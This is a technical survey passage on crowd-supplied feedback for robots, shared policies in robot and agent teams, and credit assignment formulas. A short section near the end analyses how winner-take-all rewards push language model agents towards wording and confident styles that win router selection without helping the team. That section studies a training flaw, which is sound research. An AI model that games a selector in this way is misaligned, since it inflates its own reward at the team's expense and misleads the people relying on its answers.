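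The robots did not obey more commands as the month went on. Mahoor and colleagues mainly blame the constant change of command, because robots that had evolved to obey one command were likely to be replaced under the next. Viewers also disagreed about what the commands meant. When a blue robot was told to run, one viewer marked it down because it was walking, and another marked it up and replied that this was how he ran.

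The longest trial, *Twitch Plays Robotics*, ran from 29 May 2019 to 13 March 2020. In *Crowd grounding*, Matthews and Bongard (2020) kept ten robots, each with its own body, neural network and colour. Every 30 seconds the stream showed two of them attempting the same command, and viewers typed the first letter of the colour of the more obedient one, which counted as a vote for that robot and against the other. The program deleted any robot that had fewer votes for it and more against it than some other robot. It replaced the deleted robot with a new random one half the time and with an altered copy of the better robot the other half.

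The ten robots therefore did not share a policy. A vote for the red robot did not change the other nine controllers, and could only help that robot survive and leave descendants. A new random robot inherited nothing from the earlier months of voting. With a shared policy, every vote would have affected all ten robots at once, though their different bodies would have made a single controller hard to design.

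### Matching a late vote to the right robot

In the 2015 trial, viewers saw the video 10 to 20 seconds late, and the delay varied from viewer to viewer. By the time a vote arrived, its robot had often left the simulator. Anetsberger and Bongard therefore changed the robot's colour with every new controller and asked viewers to include the colour in their votes, so that "by" meant "blue, yes". The program accepted votes only for the current robot and the one before it. Mahoor and colleagues also used colours, but warned that a delayed vote could still be counted for the wrong robot.

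In the 2019 trial, each of the ten robots had a different colour, and a robot that had just appeared could not return until three more pairs had been shown. Suppose red and green appear at noon, followed by blue and white 30 seconds later. A viewer whose video is 20 seconds behind types "r" at 40 seconds past noon, while blue and white are in the simulator. The program looks up red's most recent appearance, at noon. Red cannot appear again until two minutes past noon, so the vote can only be about the noon appearance.

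This method requires the teacher to name the agent. Cobot's program had to rely on timing alone, so it assigned some feedback to the wrong action.

### Few votes, and many from the same people

| Trial | Length | Participants | Share of behaviour that drew feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot, 2000 | 5 months | 254 | 5% of chosen actions |
| First Vermont trial, 2015 | 22 days | 424 | at least 11% of showings |
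| *Twitch Plays Robotics*, 2019–20 | 9.5 months | 827 | 1.2% of showings |

The 2015 trial has the highest share partly because Anetsberger and Bongard ended it when visitors stopped coming. *Twitch Plays Robotics* kept running through quiet periods and showed more than two million evaluations, of which 28,409 received a vote. Those 28,409 covered 641 commands, an average of about 44 per command.

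Robots received so few votes that selection was very noisy. Under the deletion rule, a single vote between two new robots was enough to delete the loser. For about half of the rated robots, the average score typically came from only one or two votes. To test whether evolution had worked, Matthews and Bongard compared each robot's approval with the age of its lineage, counted in generations since its random ancestor. They found a very weak correlation of 0.126. Almost 60% of first-generation robots received only negative votes, compared with about 40% of those in the third generation or later. This is some evidence of improvement, but not much for nine months of training. Matthews and Bongard suspect that learning too many commands at once was part of the problem, since most robots did well at only a few.

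Participants also gave very unequal amounts of feedback. The median participant gave 6 reinforcements and the mean was 38, while one person gave 3,963, roughly an eighth of the total. All votes counted equally, so that person had about 660 times the influence of the median participant. Shelton's voting method would have prevented this among teachers present at the same time, but a teacher who is alone with the agent still decides everything, as User M did with Cobot whenever nobody else was in the room. Limiting heavy voters also has a drawback when feedback is scarce, because they are the only teachers whose preferences the program can learn well.

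### Feedback that guides exploration

Cobot and the Vermont robots relied on the same few votes to learn both what people wanted and how to do it. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) separates these two tasks with a method called Human Guided Exploration. The experimenters set the goal, such as opening a slider, a microwave and a cabinet in a simulated kitchen, and the crowd only guides where the robot explores.

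Volunteers see two situations that the robot has already reached and say which is closer to the goal. A neural network fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula turns their answers into an estimated distance f for every situation. The program then picks an earlier situation s for the robot to return to, with probability

$$P(s)\;\propto\;e^{-\alpha f(s)}$$

and the robot tries random actions from there. The number α sets how far the program trusts the crowd. With α = 1 and two situations at estimated distances of 1 and 3, the robot returns to the nearer one 88% of the time. If the crowd has them the wrong way round, the robot still starts from the better one 12% of the time. With α = 0 it ignores the crowd.

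The policy learns without using the volunteers' answers. If the robot tried to open the microwave and opened the cabinet instead, its actions become a correct example of how to open the cabinet. Wrong feedback therefore wastes the robot's time but doesn't teach it that a wrong result is right. When Torne and colleagues added large amounts of noise to simulated feedback, the robot took longer but still found a solution. They argue that the policy would eventually reach the best solution with no feedback. Their comparisons with undirected exploration suggest that this could take impractically long in a large environment.

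In the crowd experiment, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 comparisons for the kitchen task. The volunteers typically spent about two minutes each, and most were acquaintances of the research team's collaborators. The robot learned better than in a second run with 1,670 comparisons from four people. Torne and colleagues infer that a wider variety of teachers does no harm. But the crowd also gave 60% more comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety itself helped.

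Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, adapted the method to physical robots that train without anyone putting them back at the start. Such a robot may be unable to return to a promising situation, so the program considers only situations it can probably reach. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room from 453 comparisons by 40 online workers over eight hours, and a robot arm learned to push a bowl from 200 comparisons by 22 workers in one hour. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations by remote control. Late answers do little harm because each comparison is about two recorded situations and remains valid after the robot has moved on.

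Another response to scarce feedback is to have the agent ask only about the actions it is least sure of. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with several trainers of varying reliability, though its tests used simulated feedback.

Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026), in *CrowdMAPS*, recorded expert demonstrations with robot arms and asked 47 people, most of whom had never used one, to suggest other actions the robot could have taken at key moments. A robot sorting two cubes, for instance, can pick up either one first. The program keeps every acceptable answer as a training example, so teachers who choose different cubes don't cancel each other out. With ten actions per moment instead of one, the average success rate rose from 38.7% to 74.2%.

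A researcher checked every suggestion and accepted between 51% and 98% of them, depending on the task. The researcher rejected suggestions that were physically impossible or that departed from the strategy the researchers had chosen. This check makes careless or dominant teachers much less of a problem, but it also means that the crowd, unlike User M and the Twitch viewers, could not change what the robot was trying to do. People took only 7 to 12 seconds per suggestion on the four timed tasks, so with a much larger crowd the researcher's checking could become the main limit.

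## The same controller for every member of a team, from evolved robots to neural networks

Each of the ten robots in *Twitch Plays Robotics* had its own controller, so a vote about one robot left the other nine unchanged. Many researchers who evolve robot teams instead copy one controller into every member. Such a team is called homogeneous, and a team whose members have different controllers is called heterogeneous. Researchers then have only one controller to design for a homogeneous team, and any robot can take over from one that breaks down. But teamwork often requires members to do different things, and identical controllers have no built-in difference for assigning roles.

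### Three identical robots in different roles

Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2003) showed in *Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots* that identical robots can divide roles among themselves. Each of their three robots was about 17 cm wide and had two wheels and four infrared sensors. A robot could detect another's body from at most 18 cm away and its infrared beam from about 30 cm, but it could not tell the two readings apart. Starting from random positions within sensor range, the robots had to move the centre of the group by one metre within three minutes, without colliding or losing contact.

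The program kept 50 candidate neural networks. It copied each one into three simulated robots and scored the team on the distance it covered, with deductions for collisions and for straying. No robot had a score of its own. The program discarded the ten worst networks and produced the next 50 from the rest, mostly with random changes. After thousands of generations, the best network succeeded in all 100 trials on the real robots. Networks from three of the six completed runs did noticeably worse on real robots than in simulation.

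The successful robots travel in a line. The front robot drives backwards, facing the middle one, and the other two drive forwards. A robot that senses nothing drives in small clockwise circles, and a robot that senses something in front turns towards it. Eventually two robots come face to face and stay there, each responding to the other's beam. The third robot then approaches one of them from behind. The signal at that robot's rear makes it move forwards, and the line sets off.

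When Quinn and colleagues removed the rear robot, the other two kept facing each other but stopped travelling. When they turned the middle robot round, the line set off in the opposite direction, and the front and rear robots swapped roles. A robot's role therefore depended on its place in the line and not on any lasting difference in its controller's memory.

### Identical and different controllers compared

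Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared homogeneous with heterogeneous teams directly. They simulated 100 teams of ten small robots, which collected tokens in a square arena 50 cm wide and took them to a target zone. Each controller was a neural network with 32 connection weights. Every team had ten three-minute trials per generation, and evolution ran for 300 generations. There were three tasks:

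- **Solo foraging.** The arena contained only small tokens. One robot could move a small token by itself and earned a point for it.
- **Cooperative foraging.** The arena contained four large tokens, each of which took at least two robots to move. A large token earned one point for every member of the team, including those who had not helped.
- **Altruistic foraging.** The arena contained six small and four large tokens, with the same points as before. A robot that left the large tokens to its teammates and collected small ones always ended up with more points than they did.

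Waibel and colleagues also varied how the program chose the parents of the next generation. Under individual selection, it chose single robots from the whole population, each with a probability proportional to its points. Under team selection, it chose teams with a probability proportional to their total points, then took a random member if the team was heterogeneous. They did 20 independent runs of each of the four combinations of team type and selection method on each task.

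| Task | Highest-scoring teams | After equalising the number of controllers tried |
|---|---|---|
| Solo foraging | Heterogeneous, individual selection | Level with homogeneous teams |
| Cooperative foraging | Homogeneous, either selection | Homogeneous teams still ahead |
| Altruistic foraging | Homogeneous, either selection | Homogeneous teams still ahead |

The last column shows results after correcting for an imbalance in the main experiment. A thousand robots have 1,000 different controllers in heterogeneous teams but only 100 in homogeneous teams, so the heterogeneous teams tried ten times as many controllers per generation and tested each one a tenth as much. To equalise the two, Waibel and colleagues cut the heterogeneous population to 100 robots and gave each homogeneous team one trial instead of ten. The heterogeneous teams' lead in solo foraging then disappeared, so it had come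 from trying more controllers, not from having different robots in a team.

On the cooperative task, the best homogeneous teams scored up to 70% higher than the heterogeneous ones, possibly because every robot received the same reward whether or not it had helped, so selection could not pick out the robots that did the carrying. To test this, Waibel and colleagues equalised the numbers again and gave five points to each of the two robots that carried a token and nothing to the rest. Individual selection now worked better than team selection for heterogeneous teams, but even with this exact credit, homogeneous teams still scored higher. Waibel and colleagues suggest that a robot in a heterogeneous team must learn to work with nine different partners, who change every generation, while a clone works only with copies of itself.

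The scoring explains much of the results on the altruistic task. In a heterogeneous team, a robot that helps move a large token earns one point for its own controller and one for each of nine rivals. A small token earns its controller the same point and gives the rivals nothing. In a homogeneous team, the other nine robots run the same controller, so a large token is worth ten points to that controller and a small one is worth one. Heterogeneous teams under individual selection collected mainly small tokens, while the other three combinations collected a larger share of the large ones.

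In another run, heterogeneous teams evolved for 300 generations under a rule that only the carriers earned points, and they learned to collect large tokens. The researchers then switched to giving every member a point. By generation 500 the robots were collecting a smaller share of the large tokens than of the small ones, and the team's total score had fallen.

### Why the choice of selection made no difference to clones

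For homogeneous teams, individual and team selection gave no significantly different results on any task. This follows from choosing parents in proportion to their points. Let $f_{c,i}$ be the points of the i-th robot that runs controller c, and let F be the total points of all robots in the population. Individual selection picks each robot with probability $f_{c,i}/F$. Picking any of the N clones means picking their controller, so the clones' probabilities add up:

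$$P_{\text{individual}}(c)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f_{c,i}}{F}$$

Under team selection, a team's score is the sum of its members' points, and the scores of all the teams still add up to F:

$$P_{\text{team}}(c)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_{c,i}}{F}$$

The two expressions are equal. Suppose the two robots in one team score 9 and 1, and the two in another score 6 and 6, for a total of 22. Individual selection picks the first team's controller with probability 9/22 + 1/22, and team selection picks it with the same probability, 10/22, or about 45%.

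The equality depends on the selection rule. A rule that always picked the best robot would choose the first team's controller because of its 9 points, while a rule that picked the best team would choose the second. Waibel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a rule that kept the best 30%, and again found no significant difference on any task.

With clones and proportional selection, feedback from teachers who score the whole team is therefore as useful as feedback from teachers who score each robot. Policy-gradient training is different because it adjusts the probability of individual actions. In the warehouse example, blaming all four robots for one robot's stop pushed the update in the wrong direction.

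Heterogeneous teams under team selection did badly on all three tasks, because selecting a good team also selects its bad controllers. However, none of the tasks rewarded specialists, and Waibel and colleagues did not test teams of partly related robots.

### Pooling experience in one network

Sharing a policy is more attractive with gradient methods than with evolution, because gradient methods use the actions within a trial to work out how to change the parameters, whereas evolution uses the trial only to decide which controllers survive. If ten robots complete 1,000 episodes each, a shared policy learns from 10,000 robot-episodes instead of the 1,000 available to each separate policy. If the ten streams of experience were independent, averaging them would reduce the noise in each update by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Robots in one team experience related events, so the actual reduction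 is smaller. A shared policy also needs only one network however large the team is, and a newly added robot can use it immediately.

Swarms are an obvious use for a shared controller because they consist of many identical robots. In *Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems*, Hüttenrauch, Šošić and Neumann (2017) simulated agents modelled on the Kilobot, a three-legged robot 33 mm across that moves by vibrating. Each agent could measure the distance to its neighbours but not their direction. All the agents used the same network, which chose each agent's actions based on that agent's own recent observations and actions. The network needed an input of fixed size, but the number of neighbours kept changing, so the distances were recorded in a histogram of fixed length.

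During training, a second network called a critic received the positions of all the agents, as an overhead camera might supply them, and estimated the team's future reward Q. The critic was not needed afterwards. The update for the shared policy μ adds up one term for each agent:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(h_i)\;\nabla_{a_i}Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)\right]$$

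Here, s is the state of the whole swarm, $h_i$ is what agent i has recently observed and done, and $a_i$ is its action. The second factor is the change in agent i's action that would most increase the expected team reward, and the first factor converts it into a change in θ. If the critic estimates that agent 3 should have turned further left, the update makes every agent turn further left after a similar history.

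With this method, Hüttenrauch and colleagues trained swarms to keep a set distance between agents and to find a hidden target together. The reward in both tasks came from a formula.

### A game that defeats a shared policy

A small game usually credited to Kuba and colleagues shows how badly sharing a policy can fail. An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, with nothing to observe. The team earns 1 if a fixed half of the agents all choose 0 and the other half all choose 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate policies can learn one of the two winning patterns and earn 1 every time.

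A shared policy that cannot tell the agents apart makes each of them choose 1 with the same probability p. Each winning pattern needs n/2 ones and n/2 zeros in particular places, and there are two such patterns, so the expected reward is

$$2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}$$

The average reward is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals $2/2^n$ for n agents. Two agents earn 0.5 on average, four earn 0.125 and ten earn about 0.002. Part of the loss comes from fixing the halves in advance. If any even split counted, 6 of the 16 patterns for four agents would succeed, and the shared policy would earn 0.375 on average.

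Adding each agent's index to its input restores the full reward, because one network can learn to output 0 for indices up to n/2 and 1 for the rest. The same label let the two cars in the earlier example take different roads. Quinn and colleagues' robots did not need an index because they could sense one another and had time to react, neither of which is possible in this game.

An index makes the right behaviour possible, but training may still fail to find it. Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, study the same question for one agent whose task passes through known phases, such as a daily cycle of traffic. A single policy that receives the phase as an input can reproduce any set of specialist policies by acting like the matching specialist in each phase. Other researchers had found that specialists sometimes did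 better, and Loussouarn and colleagues conclude that any such gap must come from learning.

In their account, specialists do better when the phases require very different behaviour, because each specialist has a simpler job to learn. They do worse when data is scarce, because each of five specialists gets only about a fifth of it. A specialist may also leave the next one in a bad starting position. The points about data and differing jobs apply equally to a team, with agents in place of phases.

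*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) derives a related result theoretically for language models that write successive parts of an answer. If the parts are independent, how much data separate specialists need depends mainly on the hardest part, but if later parts depend on earlier ones, the difficulties add up and the specialists' advantage shrinks.

### When different behaviour pays

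If a task gives agents no reason to behave differently, separate networks are a waste of data. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out which rewards make different behaviour worthwhile. In their model, N agents divide their effort among K tasks. Agent i puts a share $r_{ij}$ of its effort into task j, and its shares add up to 1. An inner function T turns the agents' efforts on one task into a score, and an outer function U combines the K scores into the team's reward:

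$$R=U\bigl(T(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\;\dots,\;T(r_{1K},\dots,r_{NK})\bigr)$$

The heterogeneity gain ΔR is the best reward available when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when they must all divide it the same way.

The main condition is about how a task's score changes when effort on it becomes more unequal but the total stays the same. A list of efforts is more unequal than another with the same total if, for every k, its k largest entries add up to at least as much as the other's k largest. For example, (1, 0) is more unequal than (0.5, 0.5). T is Schur-convex if greater inequality never lowers the score, and Schur-concave if it never raises it. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and the mean is both.

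Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is positive if greater inequality always raises a task's score and a higher score on any task raises the team's reward. The exception is when every best identical strategy puts all the agents on a single task. If T is Schur-concave, the gain is zero.

When all agents divide their effort the same way, they all put the same effort into any given task. By specialising, they could supply the same total to every task but in unequal portions, which raises the scores if T increases with inequality. If T is Schur-concave, any uneven division can be replaced by an even one with the same totals without lowering any score.

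Suppose a team has two agents, each with one unit of effort, and two tasks. Each task's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If both agents split their effort equally, each task scores 0.5 and the reward is 0.5. If each agent takes a different task, the reward is 1, a gain of 0.5. The gain also depends on the outer function, which combines the task scores into the reward. If the reward were the higher of the two scores, both agents could work on the same task and earn a reward of 1, so taking different tasks would bring no gain.

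To test the theory, Amir and colleagues compared the rewards of teams trained with separate networks and teams trained with a shared network. The table gives the separate networks' lead in a one-move game with four agents and four tasks, in a game where simulated agents steer towards goals, and in a football drill where two agents must deal with the ball and an opponent. The three columns have different scales.

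| How the team scores | Predicted gain | One-move game | Goals | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst task, each judged by its best agent | Positive | 0.69 | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Average task, each judged by its best agent | Positive | 0.72 | 0.12 | 1.18 |
| Average task, each judged by its average agent | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Worst task, each judged by its worst agent | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

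The theory predicted the right sign in every clear case, even in football, where this reward was only part of the total. For the one-move game, the theory's exact gain is 0.75 in the top two rows, slightly more than the networks achieved.

Separate networks can also make a team perform worse. In a game with eight agents and eight tasks, the team scored only if all eight chose the same task, and separate networks earned 0.75 less than a shared one. They took longer to converge on one task, and Amir and colleagues report that longer training removes the deficit. Similarly, among the evolved robots, clones learned to cooperate more easily than robots with different controllers.

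A positive gain means that the agents should behave differently, but one shared network may still allow this. In the game with goals, Amir and colleagues gave agents with a shared network a sensor that detected their teammates. The agents then began to spread out over the goals, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared as the sensor's range grew. The theory is limited because it assumes that agents have equal abilities and accounts only for the reward, although the physical layout of a task can also force agents into different roles.

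### Measuring how different agents are

One common measure, System Neural Diversity, gives every pair of agents the same observations and averages the distance between their responses:

$$\text{SND}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)\,|O|}\sum_{i<j}\;\sum_{o\in O}W_2\bigl(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\bigr)$$

O is a set of recorded observations. $W_2$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two bell curves of the same width, it is the distance between their centres. If two of three agents always respond alike and the third differs from both by 2, the three pairs have distances of 0, 2 and 2, and the SND is 1.33.

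Agents that share a policy and receive no index always have an SND of zero, because they all respond the same way to the same observation. Quinn and colleagues' robots would also score zero, although they had three distinct roles. SND measures differences between policies, so it misses differences that arise from the agents' situations.

Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that SND also misses behaviours that a whole team adopts in turn. If all the robots in a team first search and then all switch to carrying, they have the same policy at any moment, so SND is zero throughout even though the team uses two behaviours. Their alternative, Neural Manifold Diversity, averages the same distance over pairs of behaviours in use across many parallel runs, regardless of which agents use them.

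In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) measure differences in the agents' circumstances as well as in their policies. Two agents may see different things, respond differently to their surroundings, affect those surroundings differently or have different goals. A neural network learns these properties from recorded experience and produces a distance for each pair of agents. Even before two agents' policies have had time to diverge, this distance can show that they need different ones.

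### Between one network and many

Hu and colleagues use these distances to sort agents into groups that each share one policy, and they recalculate the groups from time to time during training. When 15 or 30 agents of three or five colours had to gather at landmarks of their own colour, the distances closely matched the colours. In StarCraft battles, the groups often differed from the official unit types in easy scenarios but followed them closely in hard ones. The method's rewards matched or exceeded those of the other sharing methods on every task. However, measuring the distances slowed training to 71% of the speed of full sharing, compared with 95% for fully separate networks.

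Another approach keeps a single network but lets each agent use it differently. *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) represents each layer's weights as a sum of patterns, each scaled by a strength. All agents share the patterns and about half of the strengths. For the remaining patterns, each agent has its own mask, which can weaken a pattern or switch it off. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, a mask over individual weights would need 65,536 numbers per agent, but a mask over patterns needs at most 256. With 1,024 agents, agent-specific data took up 15% of the model's memory in Prism and 99.9% in Kaleidoscope, an earlier method that masks individual weights.

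Kim and colleagues found that neither full sharing nor separate networks was always better. Full sharing did better in a foraging game and in StarCraft battles, where agents mostly need to act alike. Separate networks did better when each agent controlled different limbs of one simulated robot. All the agents received the same observation there, so a shared policy without an index had no basis for moving the front legs differently from the hind legs. Prism was competitive in both settings. On a simulated four-legged "ant" it also did better than a shared network with agent indices, although an index is in principle enough for a shared network to control each agent differently.

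These designs would limit how far a teacher's correction spreads. With groups, correcting one agent changes only the agents in its group. With masks, part of the update changes the shared patterns, which affects every agent, and the rest changes only one agent's mask. The experiments all used programmed rewards, so they don't show how well these designs would separate a correction meant for one agent from one meant for all.

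Groups and masks tie a way of behaving to a particular agent, which is a problem when agents need to exchange roles partway through a task. Büchi and colleagues give each agent a small adapter, a set of extra weights that modifies the last layer of the shared network:

$$z=W\phi(o)+\alpha\,DC\,\phi(o)$$

Here φ(o) is the output of the earlier layers, W is the shared last layer, and D and C are the two small matrices of the adapter. The program sets α so that the diversity of the adapters matches a target the developer chose. When something important happens, such as a door opening or an agent dropping out, another network gives the agents new adapters, which they keep until the next such event.

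The adapter method completed at least 95% of attempts on each of four tasks: navigation, spreading out to several targets, pushing a package and football. Plain parameter sharing did worse on all four. The best of the four comparison methods completed about 80% of attempts at spreading out, and all four had completion rates close to zero on football.

In another task, one agent had to hold a door open by standing on a plate until a teammate had gone through and stood on a second plate, and then follow. Only the adapter method solved it. When Büchi and colleagues stopped the method from issuing new adapters after the start, the last agent stayed behind the door. The method has two practical drawbacks. The developer must decide in advance what counts as an event, and the network that issues the adapters needs every agent's observations, which a swarm with only local sensing could not supply.

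## Which agent earned the team's reward, from difference rewards to language model teams

Team scores alone are enough to evolve clones, but gradient training also requires working out which agent's action led to the reward. Even if we know the group's reward G and trust it, each agent i still needs a signal $X_i$ to multiply its own terms in the update.

### Four formulas for credit

**Shared reward** gives every agent $X_i=G$. It costs nothing beyond the reward itself.

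**The difference reward**, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer set out in 2001, compares what happened with what would have happened if agent i had done something else:

$$D_i=G(a)-G(a_{-i},c_i)$$

Here $a$ is the list of all the agents' actions, $a_{-i}$ is the same list without agent $i$'s action, and $c_i$ is a fixed default, such as standing still or being absent. Each agent requires one extra evaluation of the reward, usually in a simulator.

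**The counterfactual baseline** comes from COMA, an algorithm that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. It replaces the fixed default with an average over everything the agent might have done:

$$A_i=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi(a_i'\mid o_i)\,Q\bigl(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\bigr)$$

Q is a critic's estimate of the team's future reward in state s, as in the training of the simulated Kilobots. COMA needs no new episodes, but it has to compute Q for every possible action of every agent. That is easy for a robot with five moves, but a language model has far too many possible answers to sum over, as Ben-Gal and Tong point out.

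**The Shapley value**, from Lloyd Shapley's work on game theory in 1953, averages what agent i adds when the agents join the team one at a time in random order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$\mathcal N$ is the full team of N agents, and v(S) is what the group S would earn by itself. An exact calculation needs the value of every possible group, which is 512 groups for nine agents and more than a million for twenty.

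The difference reward and the Shapley value can disagree even for two agents. In the table, the default for the difference reward is that the agent is absent.

| Task | One agent alone earns | Both earn | Difference reward of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent can do it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| It takes both agents | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Shapley values always add up to the team's reward, but here they are the same for two very different tasks. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this kind of information loss is unavoidable when agents interact, meaning that what one agent adds depends on who else is present. One number per agent then cannot account for the value of every group. An agent's contribution has to be stated relative to a particular group $S$, as $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, and the Shapley value is one way of averaging those numbers.

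Gradient training requires updates that point, on average, in the direction that raises the team's reward. Unlike employees' shares of a bonus, the agents' shares of credit don't have to add up to the total.

### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

Consider any signal of the form $X_i=G-B_i$, and write $\psi_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)$ for the direction that makes agent i's action more likely. Subtracting the baseline changes the update by $-\psi_iB_i$. If $B_i$ does not depend on agent i's own action, then for any given observation this change averages to zero:

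$$\mathbb E[\psi_iB_i]=\mathbb E[B_i]\sum_{a_i}\pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)=\mathbb E[B_i]\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{a_i}\pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)=0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1 for every θ. The baseline may depend on what the other agents did, as long as they did not react to agent i's action. When agents act simultaneously, the difference reward and COMA both meet this condition, because the quantity they subtract does not depend on the action agent i took.

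Ben-Gal and Tong call signals of this kind contribution signals. On average, they all give the same update as shared reward, so they can improve on it only by reducing noise.

The warehouse example shows how large the improvement can be. Suppose each robot stops with probability 50%, and the reward is −1 if robot 2 stops and 0 otherwise, whatever the other robots do. As before, $\psi_i$ is +0.5 for stopping and −0.5 for driving on.

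| Signal | Average change in θ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | −0.25 | 0.66 |
| Difference reward, default "drive on" | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual baseline | −0.25 | 0 |

Robot 2's reward averages −0.5, and the counterfactual baseline subtracts that average. If the robot stops, its signal is −0.5 and the update is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. If it drives on, its signal is +0.5 and the update is 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25. The other three robots get a signal of zero because the reward would have been the same whatever they did.

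For N robots, the variance under shared reward is 2N − 1 times the variance under the difference reward. Under shared reward, four robots would therefore need 7 times as many minutes of experience to estimate the direction equally well, and a hundred would need 199 times as many. These figures assume that the program can calculate exactly what would have happened otherwise, which is rarely true.

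### Paying only the agent whose answer was used

In many language model systems, several agents each write an answer, and a program called a router picks one to use. Only the chosen answer gets a score. An obvious rule, which Ben-Gal and Tong call winner-take-all, is to reward only the agent that wrote that answer.

In their example, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A right answer scores 1. Agent 1's contribution is the team's expected reward minus the expected reward if only agent 2 were available.

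| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team's expected reward | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both answers are right, the team would have scored 1 without agent 1, but winner-take-all gives agent 1 an average reward of 0.8. In every row, agent 1's reward exceeds its contribution by exactly the reward agent 2 loses because agent 1 is there. That loss is 0.8 if agent 2 is right and 0 if it is wrong.

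The excess reward distorts training only when agent 1 can affect its own chance of being selected. If the router picked agent 1 with probability 0.8 whatever it wrote, the excess would not depend on agent 1's answer and would average out like any other baseline. But suppose both agents' answers are right and agent 1 finds a wording that raises its chance of selection from 0.8 to 0.9. Agent 1's reward rises by 0.1 while the team's reward stays the same, so training reinforces the wording.

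Ben-Gal and Tong turn this into a theorem. Let $U_j$ be the reward that the team earns, on average, through answers by agent j, so that the team's expected reward is the sum of all the $U_j$. The gap between the average winner-take-all update for agent i and the correct one is

$$b_i=-\nabla_{\theta_i}\sum_{j\neq i}U_j$$

The rule ignores how agent i's behaviour affects the rewards that come through the other agents. In eight small simulated systems where everything could be computed exactly, teams trained with shared reward closed an average of 99% of the gap between their starting reward and the optimum. Winner-take-all teams closed 85% on average and finished lower in all eight systems. In the experiments with language models, the measurements were too noisy to detect the bias.

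### What changes when the agents share their parameters

The agents that Ben-Gal and Tong trained had separate adapters on a common base model, and their proofs also assume separate parameters. The main results nevertheless carry over to a shared policy. With a single θ, the update is a sum over agents:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{i=1}^N\psi_i\,G\right]=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{i=1}^N\psi_i\,(G-B_i)\right]$$

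The argument that a baseline averages to zero applies to each term separately, so it holds whether the terms update one θ or many. Shared reward still gives an unbiased gradient, and better credit assignment can improve only the speed or steadiness of learning.

Winner-take-all remains biased even though the agents competing for selection are copies of one policy. Suppose two copies each write either a cautious answer, which is always right, or a confident-sounding one, which is right 80% of the time. The router picks a confident-sounding answer over a cautious one, and picks at random if both have the same style. The team would do best if both copies were always cautious. Each copy currently chooses either style with equal probability, and increasing θ makes the confident style more likely.

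| The two answers | Chance | Average reward | Change in θ: shared reward | Change in θ: winner-take-all | Change in θ: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both confident | 25% | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 | 0 |
| One of each | 50% | 0.8 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Both cautious | 25% | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average | | | −0.05 | +0.175 | −0.05 |

Winner-take-all reward pushes the shared policy towards the worse style. A confident answer wins the selection, and the update includes the winning copy's gain but not the other copy's loss. Shared reward and the contribution signal both push the policy in the right direction, but the contribution signal varies far less from case to case.

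If the router ignores the answers and picks at random, winner-take-all is better because only the chosen answer is related to the reward. Shared reward also includes the terms of the other N − 1 agents, which average to zero but add noise. With nine agents and no baseline, the mean squared update is roughly nine times as large as under winner-take-all. A chat service would make the same mistake if it also applied one user's thumbs up to eight other people's conversations.

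Noise measured agent by agent does not translate exactly to a shared policy. The mean squared size of a shared update is

$$\mathbb E\Bigl\|\sum_i\psi_iX_i\Bigr\|^2=\sum_i\mathbb E\bigl[\|\psi_i\|^2X_i^2\bigr]+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb E\bigl[(\psi_i\cdot\psi_j)\,X_iX_j\bigr]$$

Experiments with separate adapters measure only the first sum. The second sum can be positive or negative, so a signal that halves each agent's noise may reduce the noise in the shared update by more than half or by less than half.

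### Estimating what would have happened

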